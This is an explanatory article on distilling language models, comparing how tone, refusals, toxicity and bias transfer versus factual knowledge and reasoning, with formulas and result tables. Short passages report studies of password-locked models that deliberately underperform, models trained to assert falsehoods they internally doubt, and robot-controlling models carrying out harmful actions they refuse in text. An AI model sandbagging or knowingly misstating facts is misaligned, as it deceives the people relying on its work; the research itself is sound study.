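# Which traits survive when a strong model is fine-tuned on a weaker model's text

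## What it means to train one model on another's text

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers often train one such model on text that another has written, usually because the other model is better at something or because its output costs less than human writing. Researchers call the model that writes the text the teacher, the model that learns from it the student, and the procedure distillation. Distillation changes the student but seldom makes it a copy of the teacher. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues reported that models trained to imitate ChatGPT had taken on its style far more than its knowledge. That result suggests that dispositions such as tone, refusals and willingness to cause harm pass between models more easily than factual knowledge and reasoning skill do. If so, a developer might use a weak but well-behaved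 model to shape the conduct of a stronger one without making the stronger one less able. Testing this claim takes some care because the training itself disturbs a model and because dispositions are hard to separate from capabilities.

### How the training works

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, its developer runs it on a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The model learns most of what it knows about the world at this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model in the same way on a far smaller set of prompts and responses, which makes a general text predictor respond like an assistant.

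For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the response before token $t$. In words, it is the average negative log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's tokens, and training pushes it down. Suppose a response has three tokens, to which the student gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. Their negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61, so the loss is 1.80, and the one token that the student would hardly ever have written makes up 85% of it. Training therefore works hardest where the teacher writes differently from the student.

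The formula contains no term for tone, truth or values. As Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM See, LLM Do*, the objective doesn't depend on how the teacher's text is better or worse than the student's. The student learns whatever helps it predict that text. The datasets are also modest. Shimabucoro and colleagues used responses to 52,000 prompts, and like many researchers they froze the student's original weights and trained only a small set of added ones (a method called LoRA). A given fact may appear once in such a dataset, while a tone recurs in every response, which is one reason to expect the two to transfer differently.

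### Text or full probabilities

A teacher can also hand over more than its text. At each position it has a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the student can learn to match all of them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at one position as

$$\ell_{\text{KD}} = -\sum_{a} q(a \mid c)\log p_\theta(a \mid c) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

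Here $c$ is the prompt plus the response so far, and $q$ holds the teacher's probabilities. The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the teacher. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. If the teacher would continue a sentence with "sorry" 60% of the time, "afraid" 30% and "unable" 10%, this method gives the student all three probabilities, whereas a sampled text contains only one of the words.

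*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the SFT loss from the loss on probabilities by replacing the full comparison with a single token sampled from the teacher and dropping the part that the student cannot affect. Training on text is thus a noisy version of training on probabilities. With unlimited text, both would move the student towards the same probabilities, but many of the teacher's weaker preferences never appear in a few thousand responses.

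Training on text still has practical advantages over matching the teacher's probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models often withhold the probabilities. Models from different families, meaning different pretrained weights or different developers' recipes, may also split text into different tokens, in which case their probabilities do not line up. The standard matching objective in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) assumes a shared tokenizer. But training on text requires a teacher that can produce usable text. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares both methods on subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to that trait. For one list of symbols, none of 576 pilot responses had the required format, leaving no valid training examples.

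Song and Zheng stress that both methods, in their ordinary form, train the student on passages that the teacher began, whereas in use the student has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. A student can therefore fit the teacher's text well and still behave differently when it generates text on its own. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch by having the student generate the text while the teacher supplies only the guidance.

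### Dispositions and capabilities

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* covers 28 behavioural tendencies, put the distinction informally: a capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. "Disposition" is another word for propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is

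$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is now the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

with $A$ a scaling factor, so that success is likely only when the tendency $\theta$ lies in a band between $b_l$ and $b_u$. One of their examples offers 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a probability of one half, or 500 dollars with a probability of 1%. The middle option is worth most on average. A reckless model picks the long shot and a timid one takes the 10 dollars, and both may be perfectly able to do the sum.

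The two capabilities at issue here are factual knowledge and reasoning skill. TriviaQA measures factual knowledge by the share of general-knowledge questions a model answers correctly, and GSM8K measures reasoning skill by the share of mathematical word problems it solves. ManagerBench measures a disposition by putting a model in charge of an operation and counting how often it gives up progress on its objective to avoid a stated risk of human harm.

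Fine-tuning can change how often a model avoids harm with little effect on its general knowledge and reasoning. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, pushing one copy towards accepting harm and another towards avoiding it. The original avoided harm in 51% of ManagerBench's harm scenarios, the first copy in 25% and the second in 56%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, all three scored between 74.0% and 74.5%.

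Refusals are more complicated, because a model can decline a request as dangerous only if it recognises the danger. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave leading models control of a robot and instructions such as "put the can on the burner", where the can held compressed air. The models refused 73% of the harmful requests in text, but only 19% when they steered a simulated robot's gripper from camera images. On the physical robot, models went along with the burner request in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models raised those hazards in text. But missing knowledge does not explain every failure. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol identified a doll as a doll and stabbed it anyway, although it had refused that request in every text sample.

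Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, gave nine models harmful spoken requests over first-person video and tested separately whether each model understood what the user wanted and what harm would follow. The models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest. A student that refuses less after fine-tuning may therefore have become more willing to help with harm, or worse at noticing it.

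A test that marks a declined answer as wrong can also make a model that has only become reluctant look as if it has lost knowledge. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three models to decline both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge, and found that the two kinds of refusal share much of their internal mechanism. When the safety training came first, the models refused often but also lost a good deal of accuracy on knowledge questions. One remedy is to count refusals of harmless requests separately, as *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) does alongside its TriviaQA and GSM8K results.

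### Three fates of a trait, and a ratio to tell them apart

After fine-tuning, a trait may have moved to the teacher's level or stayed at the student's original level. It may also have drifted to a level that neither model started at, because any update to the weights can change behaviour that the training text doesn't cover.

A student can pick up some of its teacher's traits and not others. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students were trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the test CL-bench. Its student picked up its habit of reasoning at length but scored 19.7, the lowest of the students. A trait can also drift away from both models' original levels. In 2024, Shimabucoro and colleagues had models complete each of 300 provocative prompts 25 times, and scored the most toxic completion for each prompt from 0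 to 100. Mixtral-8x7B averaged 65.2 and LLaMa2-7B averaged 71.7, but Mixtral averaged 86.5 after training on LLaMa2-7B's responses to ordinary prompts. They point to an earlier hypothesis that a model may forget some of its safety training when it learns from ordinary instruction data.

The transfer ratio puts these outcomes on one scale:

$$R = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

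A ratio of 1 means the student reached the teacher's level, and 0 means it did not move. A negative ratio means it moved away from the teacher, and a ratio above 1 means it moved past the teacher's level. Mixtral's toxicity has a ratio of about 3.3, so the ratio can't be read as the amount of a trait that transferred.

The ratio counts every change as transfer from the teacher, whatever the cause. In an invented example, a student refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and its teacher refuses 40. After fine-tuning on the teacher's text, the student refuses 60, so the ratio is (60 − 80) / (40 − 80) = 0.5, and half of the difference between the two models appears to have transferred. A second copy of the student, the control, is fine-tuned for just as long on the same prompts, but with responses that the student wrote itself. If the control refuses 62, fine-tuning alone accounts for 18 of the 20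 lost refusals and the teacher's text for only 2. Replacing "student before" with the control gives (60 − 62) / (40 − 62) = 0.09, or almost no transfer. A control can also reveal transfer that the plain ratio misses. If the teacher had refused 95 requests and the student 80 both before and after, the plain ratio would be 0, but with the control at 62 it would be 0.55, because the teacher's text had prevented the drop seen in the control.

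Something like the invented case happened when Shimabucoro and colleagues also trained Mixtral on its own responses. Its toxicity rose from 65.2 to 71.1, which by the plain ratio closed 90% of the gap to LLaMa2-7B, even though the training data included none of LLaMa2-7B's text. In theory, training a model on its own text should hardly change it, because the divergence term above starts at zero when student and teacher are the same model, so the expected loss cannot fall further. But the student does drift in real training, which uses a finite sample that is often filtered or drawn in some altered way.

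Training a student on its own text is still an imperfect control, because another model's text contains more tokens to which the student assigns low probability, and training on those tokens changes the student more. A stricter control uses a neutral teacher, a version of the same teacher without the trait in question. Tang and Yen trained some students on answers from the unmodified Qwen3-32B and others on answers from its harm-accepting and harm-avoiding copies. All the teachers answered the same questions, so differences between the students can be attributed to the teacher's disposition. An off-the-shelf teacher usually has no neutral version, in which case the student's own text may be the best control available.

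König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, subtract a control student's rate when they calculate the transfer ratio. They used the same model as teacher and student, suppressed the teacher's refusals by altering its internal activations, and trained the student on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. For Llama-2-7B, at one strong setting, the altered teacher complied with 94% of harmful requests, its student with 25%, and a control student trained on the unaltered teacher's text with 2%. The unaltered teacher complied with 1%, so the ratio is (25 − 2) / (94 − 1), or about 0.25. A small change in the teacher can make the ratio misleading. At the mildest setting for Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher's compliance rose from 4% to 5%, and the student complied with 7% of requests against the control's 6%. This gives a ratio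 of 1, or "complete" transfer, based on a difference of one response in a hundred. König and colleagues call that estimate unreliable, and any such ratio is hard to interpret without the raw rates.

### Why the direction matters

Most distillation trains a weaker student to imitate a stronger teacher. The question about capability is then how much the student improves, and it may fail to improve simply because it is too small or trains too briefly. Song and Zheng describe scaling experiments in which, at a fixed student size and amount of training, using better teachers improved the student up to a point and then made it worse.

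When the teacher is weaker than the student, the gap between their scores changes sign. The teacher has little knowledge to give, so the question is whether the student keeps what it had. On a knowledge test, a ratio of 1 now means that the student has fallen to its teacher's level, and 0 means that it has kept its own score, which is what a developer wants. The loss rewards predicting the teacher's errors as much as predicting its correct answers, and a strong model may be able to learn those errors. On seven common-sense and reasoning benchmarks, Mixtral averaged 70.2 and LLaMa2-7B averaged 60.0. After training on LLaMa2-7B's text, Mixtral fell to 65.6, while a control trained on Mixtral's own text scored 69.4. Measured against that control, Mixtral had moved about 40% of the way down to its teacher. This is a single pair of models from 2024, but it shows that a weaker teacher's text can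 harm a stronger student.

Dispositions, unlike capabilities, do not rank from weaker to stronger. A weak model's tone or caution is just different, and a stronger student has no obvious difficulty producing it. Evidence from the usual setup, in which a stronger teacher trains a weaker student, therefore extends to weaker teachers more plausibly for dispositions than for capabilities, although a stronger student's habits might also be harder to change. Model size alone does not show which model was stronger, because a recent small model can outscore an older large one. Only test scores for both models can show that the teacher was weaker.

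## Tone and factual knowledge in the 2023 imitation experiments

By early 2023, several groups had trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, put it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained similar models and measured them in more ways in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). The claim that tone passes between models more easily than knowledge comes largely from this study, in which the model being imitated was always the stronger one.

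### What the students picked up

The students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and LLaMA with 7 or 13 billion. The main training set contained about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, plus ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and Discord channels. Gudibande and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 0.3 to 150 million tokens and trained each student on ChatGPT's words with the ordinary SFT loss. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' and ChatGPT's answers to 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. The team also tested the students on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Natural Questions (factual questions about Wikipedia topics) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

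The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training on the broad mixture raised none of the benchmark scores and lowered some. Using more data didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

The difference was in style. The table gives the study's figures and the transfer ratios calculated from them. For the style rows, the "after" column shows results for a LLaMA student trained on 150 million tokens, and the ChatGPT column uses a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt, because ChatGPT's answers vary.

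| Trait | Student before | Student after | ChatGPT | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 0.97 |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 0.87 |
| Sounds authoritative, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% | 1.00 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA 7B, broad mixture | 17 | 10 | 31 | −0.50 |
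| Natural Questions, LLaMA 13B, broad mixture | 20 | 15 | 31 | −0.45 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA 7B, targeted questions | 17 | 22 | 31 | 0.36 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA 13B, targeted questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 0.64 |

Training on 20 million tokens was enough to raise the share of answers with an authoritative tone from 57% to 99%. In one example, ChatGPT and the student both explained how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method, using an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's was wrong throughout. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject has little chance of telling which is more accurate.

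The students also became less toxic as the amount of ChatGPT text increased, as measured on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw out offensive continuations. Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the students learning to abstain as ChatGPT does. Some of the change may come from assistant-style training in general, because a raw LLaMA model continues whatever text it receives and almost any such training would alter that.

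The negative ratios for factual accuracy probably overstate how much factual knowledge the students lost. An answer on Natural Questions counts as correct only if it exactly matches a short reference answer, and the students had just been trained to write like a chatbot. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the conversational training text and the tests. They also did not train a control student on its own text.

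Factual accuracy did rise when the training text resembled the test. The team gave ChatGPT ten question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and had it write about 6,000 more. Training on these pairs closed between a third and two thirds of the students' gap to ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitating a teacher on one narrow task is far more feasible than imitating it broadly. It's less clear that the students improved by learning facts from ChatGPT. Six thousand pairs can state only a small part of what the test covers, and training on them also teaches students to answer in a few words, which improves their scores. Some of the gain probably came from facts that LLaMA already had but hadn't been producing in the right form.

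The paper concluded that imitation can't close a gap in capability and that developers should build better base models instead. This conclusion has held up poorly for reasoning, since later student models gained a great deal from training on stronger models' worked solutions. It has held up better for factual knowledge, and later experiments help explain why.

### Does fine-tuning only teach a manner?

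Gudibande and colleagues pointed out that their students had seen perhaps a thousandth as much text in fine-tuning as in pretraining. They thought fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to bring out what it already knows. In the same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis in *LIMA*. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

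Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples, mostly answers from forums and how-to articles, plus some that the team wrote. People judged its responses equal to GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. It also beat a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 model-written responses, and adding just 30 sample dialogues greatly improved its conversation over several turns. But the team relied mostly on people's preferences, which had failed to reveal the factual errors of ChatGPT's imitators. Their result shows how few examples are needed to teach a style that people like, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge.

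Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis more directly in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They took the base version of LLaMA2 and changed only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They trained that layer to match the probabilities of LLaMA2-chat, the stronger, finished assistant. Changing the last layer can alter the choice of words but not the earlier processing. In the 7-billion-weight model, this training removed all the measured toxicity and all the harmful answers, as the full chat training had. Accuracy on mathematical word problems rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, well short of the chat model's 23.0%. Averaged over two model sizes, training the last layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. In one problem, the altered model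 set out its steps as neatly as the chat model but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

These results fit the claimed asymmetry rather well, with one complication. When Chen and colleagues tried the LIMA recipe on the same base models, the models became slightly more toxic and more willing to answer harmful requests. The LIMA data included only 13 examples of declining a toxic or malicious prompt. A disposition may be easy to pass on, but the training text still has to contain enough examples of it.

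Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that people have disagreed about the hypothesis because nobody had defined "superficial". They propose to count information. The complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that level with the model's help:

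$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of weight changes, all of which count towards its length. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the experiments give upper bounds. Untouched base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K word problems. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly the size of a short paragraph, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, which supports the hypothesis. But the smallest model, SmolLM3, reached its best score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, and its developers' own post-training raised that best score from 58.4% to 82.8%.

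Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to the last-layer test. Retraining that layer takes a longer program and gives lower accuracy than other methods, so the part it fails to recover isn't necessarily deep. The newer studies are consistent with a modest form of the hypothesis, in which very little information can bring out much of what a pretrained model can do, but later training can still add something beyond format. The tasks in the 2026 study were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so it doesn't establish whether this holds for factual knowledge.

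### Separating the two sources

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, found a way to combine one model's pretraining with another's fine-tuning without training anything. At each position they take the large base model's log-probability for a token and add the change that fine-tuning made in a small model:

$$\log \tilde p(y_t) = \log p^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(y_t) + \left[\log p^{\text{small}}_{\text{tuned}}(y_t) - \log p^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(y_t)\right] - \log Z$$

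All the probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far, and $Z$ makes the results sum to one. Their example asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. With invented numbers, the small base model gives 60% to the year, 20% to Paris, which is correct, and 20% to another city. After fine-tuning, it favours places over the year but still doesn't distinguish between the cities, giving 2% to the year and 49% to each city. Fine-tuning has multiplied the year's probability by about 0.03 and each city's by 2.45. The large base model also gives 60% to the year, but it gives 36% to Paris and only 4% to the other city. Multiplying its probabilities by these factors gives Paris 88%. This result combines the small model's fine-tuning, which shifts probability from the year to the cities, with the large model's factual knowledge, which favours Paris.

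Mitchell and colleagues combined base models of one size with fine-tuning from another in three model families, and tested them on everyday requests and questions about science and history. Combining a large base model with a small model's fine-tuning closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large assistants. Combining a small base with a large model's fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness, meaning the estimated chance that a critical user would be satisfied, though the larger base also made answers somewhat more helpful. GPT-4 scored the answers. On a sample of 100, it agreed with human raters only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained a factual error, but it was usually right in the disagreements that the team checked by hand.

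In the first of these combinations, a small model's behaviour steers a large model. Chen and colleagues later reported that the shallow changes they extracted from a smaller model also worked when attached to a larger one. Neither method trains the large model on the small model's text, so neither shows what the large model would learn from that text, including its mistakes.

### Why new facts are slow to learn and costly to add

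*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on facts. The student was Google's PaLM 2-S, and the questions and correct answers came from a public database, not from a teacher model. The researchers first asked the base model each question many times, using ten different sets of worked examples, and called a fact unknown if the right answer never appeared. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

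The model fitted the unknown facts far more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on fresh questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm. With longer training the model learned them as well, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple linear formula fits the results closely:

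$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and the two $N$s count the examples of each kind that the model has learned. The predicted accuracy is 44.2% for a model that has learned a dataset of only known facts and 28.6% for one that has learned a dataset of only unknown facts. After 50 passes of training on unknown facts alone, accuracy on facts that the model had reliably known fell to 55.8%, from 95.6% at the early peak.

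Gekhman and colleagues agree with the LIMA claim that most knowledge comes from pretraining, but they found that fine-tuning teaches more than a format. The choice of fine-tuning examples changed how well a model used its knowledge. Training on facts that the model got right only some of the time worked better than training on facts it always got right.

That experiment used a single model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated it with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and got the same pattern. Accuracy on known facts left out of the training data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. Accuracy did not fall when the training data contained only known facts.

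Training only the attention layers, which carry information from one part of the text to another, taught the model the question-and-answer format almost perfectly. It picked up about 1% of the new facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones. Training all the weights taught it 95% of the new facts but left it with 78.0% accuracy on the old ones. Format and facts are therefore separable inside the model, at least when the format is as simple as a short answer, which is less complicated to learn than a persona.

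As for the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues point to interference between similar facts. They treat a model's memory as a set of links between keys (the internal representations of subjects) and answers. When the model learns that a new subject with key $k_{\text{new}}$ has answer $a$, the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject with key $k_{\text{old}}$ changes by approximately

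$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the directions that stand for the two answers, and $\bar u$ is the average direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how alike the two subjects are. The team taught a model that an invented city, "Bergadena", was in Greece, along with thousands of similar inventions, and it began to misplace real cities such as Milan. When random codes replaced the city-like names, there was little damage. At a million new facts, the invented cities cost 39 points of accuracy on real ones and the codes at most 4.

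Most of these difficulties don't apply to tone. It recurs in every response, and the model has little new information to store because its pretraining data already included many numbered lists and polite refusals.

The 2023 pattern also shows up in newer models. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of responses written by an older OpenAI model, though it is unclear which of the two models is stronger. After fine-tuning, a judge model preferred Qwen's answers to a reference in 50.5% of cases, up from 38.8%, while Qwen's accuracy on facts learned before fine-tuning fell from 82.0% to 79.5%.

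### If the teacher knows less than the student

The case is different with a weaker teacher, because a stronger student already knows most of what the teacher gets right. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training on known facts did no harm and often helped. The problem is the teacher's errors. A false answer that the student would never give counts as unknown by their test, even if the student knows the true one. A student would therefore probably learn a weak teacher's errors slowly, and be harmed by them if training went on long enough. This is an extrapolation, because Gekhman and colleagues trained only on correct answers and warned that invented facts might behave differently. Kaplan and colleagues' account adds a reason for concern, since a false statement about a real city is closely related to the facts it could disturb.

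Gudibande and colleagues warned that a student trained to state things it doesn't know may learn to make things up. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this on Qwen3-4B using human-written responses. They broke each response into separate claims, checked which ones the base model could recall, and built training sets that differed in the share of known claims. They then asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people. The model trained only on known claims declined 214 times, and evidence supported 51.8% of the claims it did make. The model trained on a set in which half the claims were unknown declined 13 times, and evidence supported 39.5% of its claims. However, the model trained only on known claims supplied far fewer correct facts overall.

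Kaplan and colleagues doubt that learned guessing explains the loss of old knowledge. When they trained the model on random codes, it got just as much practice at answering questions it had no basis for answering, yet it forgot almost nothing. The two findings are compatible because Becker and colleagues measured how a model behaves when it doesn't know something, while Kaplan and colleagues measured whether it could still produce what it did know.

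Guessing is better described as a disposition than as a gap in knowledge, and a student model may pick it up from a weak teacher as readily as other habits of tone. Text from a teacher that answers everything confidently would encourage guessing even where the student has learned the facts. Training on admissions of ignorance can make a model answer less often. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", their model answered only 58.7% of the test questions, though it was right more often when it did. Those admissions matched gaps in the student's own knowledge, whereas a weak teacher's would match the teacher's gaps, so the student might learn to withhold answers it could have given.

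An ordinary benchmark can't show whether the student has lost an ability or only stopped showing it. Mixtral's lower scores after training on LLaMa2-7B's text, for instance, could reflect either. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the forgetting they observed may be a failure to retrieve facts that are still there. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) offers more direct evidence that ability can survive imitation training. Models trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password often recovered their full ability after a few good demonstrations. This is a favourable case for recovery, because the password examples kept the skill in use throughout training.

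*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to assert false facts, one fact per model, with instructions never to admit that they were false. Every model gave the false answer on new questions, yet many still represented the true fact as more likely. The more strongly a model represented the true fact, the more often it gave misaligned answers to test questions about its general conduct. This is a correlation across facts in fine-tuned versions of a single model, and a weak teacher's honest mistakes come with no instruction to deceive. If the effect also occurs with honest mistakes, a student that learned its teacher's errors while still representing the correct answers as more likely could end up with worse conduct as well as worse answers.

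## Length, toxicity and social bias when the teacher is the smaller model

In all of Gudibande and colleagues' imitation experiments, the teacher, ChatGPT, was stronger than the student. In 2024, Shimabucoro and colleagues trained Mixtral-8x7B on text from LLaMa2-7B, a smaller model that scored lower on all seven benchmarks. They measured Mixtral's benchmark scores and the length, toxicity and social bias of its output, so we can compare how much each one changed.

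The results only partly fit the claimed asymmetry. Mixtral's sentences became about as easy to read as LLaMa2-7B's, and its social bias fell to about the same level. But Mixtral lost some skill, and its answers became longer and more toxic than those of either original model.

### What moved, and how far

The training prompts were the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, which are neutral everyday requests. LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral each answered them in at most 512 tokens. Three students (LLaMa2-7B, LLaMa2-13B and Mixtral) then trained on each set of answers for a single pass, making six teacher-student pairs. The two pairs in which a student trained on its own text serve as controls. The team compressed the students' weights to save memory, but it also measured the "before" scores on compressed models, so compression doesn't explain the changes.

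The table shows how Mixtral changed, with transfer ratios calculated from the study's figures. The last column shows the change from the control, the copy of Mixtral trained on its own text.

| Trait | Mixtral before | After LLaMa2-7B's text | After its own text | LLaMa2-7B | Transfer ratio | Ratio against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven benchmarks | 70.24 | 65.64 | 69.35 | 59.97 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
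| ARC-Challenge | 62.71 | 50.94 | 59.73 | 43.77 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Reading difficulty (Gunning-Fog) | 13.79 | 12.85 | 14.61 | 12.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Length in tokens | 147.8 | 346.2 | 133.8 | 196.6 | 4.07 | 3.38 |
| Toxicity | 65.20 | 86.51 | 71.11 | 71.74 | 3.26 | 24.4 |
| Gender bias (BBQ) | 10.05 | 4.65 | 10.58 | 7.02 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| Bias, average of six BBQ categories | 11.4 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 6.9 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

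The loss of skill was uneven. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, Mixtral lost almost 12 points, which closed 62% of the gap to its weaker teacher. A control version of Mixtral, trained on its own text, lost 3 points, and measured from the control's score, the weaker teacher's text still closed 55% of the gap. On OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, Mixtral fell from 37.0 to 33.0, just below LLaMa2-7B's 33.4. But on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 75.8 against the control's 75.6, so the weaker teacher's text did no extra damage. The losses were also small on BoolQ, where a passage contains the answer. Mixtral seems to have lost the most on questions that require it to supply facts, although this pattern comes from only a handful of tests. RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, doesn't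 fit the pattern, but RTE scores varied erratically for all the students.

Shimabucoro and colleagues call Mixtral's loss slight, which is fair for its average score but hardly fair for ARC-Challenge. They also trained LLaMa2-13B on text from LLaMa2-7B, whose average score was only three points lower. The 13B model's ARC-Challenge score fell from 46.2 to 40.8, below the teacher's 43.8.

Reading difficulty is the clearest case of transfer. The Gunning-Fog index uses sentence length and the share of long words to estimate how many years of schooling a text requires. After training on LLaMa2-7B's text, Mixtral's score fell from 13.79 to 12.85, almost exactly LLaMa2-7B's original 12.86, while the control's score rose. A second measure, which counts long words per sentence, gives a ratio of 0.90. Transfer also occurred in the other direction, with LLaMa2-7B's score rising to 13.76 after training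 on Mixtral's text.

Length and toxicity behaved quite differently, as the results for all six pairs show.

| Student | Teacher | Toxicity: student before | Toxicity: teacher | Toxicity: student after | Length: student before | Length: teacher | Length: student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | itself | 71.7 | 71.7 | 64.4 | 197 | 197 | 191 |
| LLaMa2-7B | Mixtral | 71.7 | 65.2 | 77.2 | 197 | 148 | 330 |
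| LLaMa2-13B | LLaMa2-7B | 64.2 | 71.7 | 79.7 | 199 | 197 | 257 |
| LLaMa2-13B | Mixtral | 64.2 | 65.2 | 80.5 | 199 | 148 | 285 |
| Mixtral | LLaMa2-7B | 65.2 | 71.7 | 86.5 | 148 | 197 | 346 |
| Mixtral | itself | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 148 | 148 | 134 |

Whenever a student learned from another model, its answers became longer and more toxic than either model's had been. If the student had only inherited the teacher's traits, it would have ended up somewhere between its own starting level and the teacher's. LLaMa2-7B became more toxic after learning from Mixtral, although Mixtral was the less toxic of the two.

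LLaMa2-13B allows a fairer test because it was fine-tuned separately on text from two teachers, and any general effect of fine-tuning on another model's text should be similar in both cases. Its toxicity ended at 79.7 with the more toxic teacher and 80.5 with the less toxic one, so the teacher's own toxicity made no visible difference. But its reading difficulty ended at 12.2 with LLaMa2-7B and 13.5 with Mixtral, and its ARC-Challenge score ended at 40.8 and 47.1, respectively. Both differences are in the direction expected if the student inherits these traits from its teacher.

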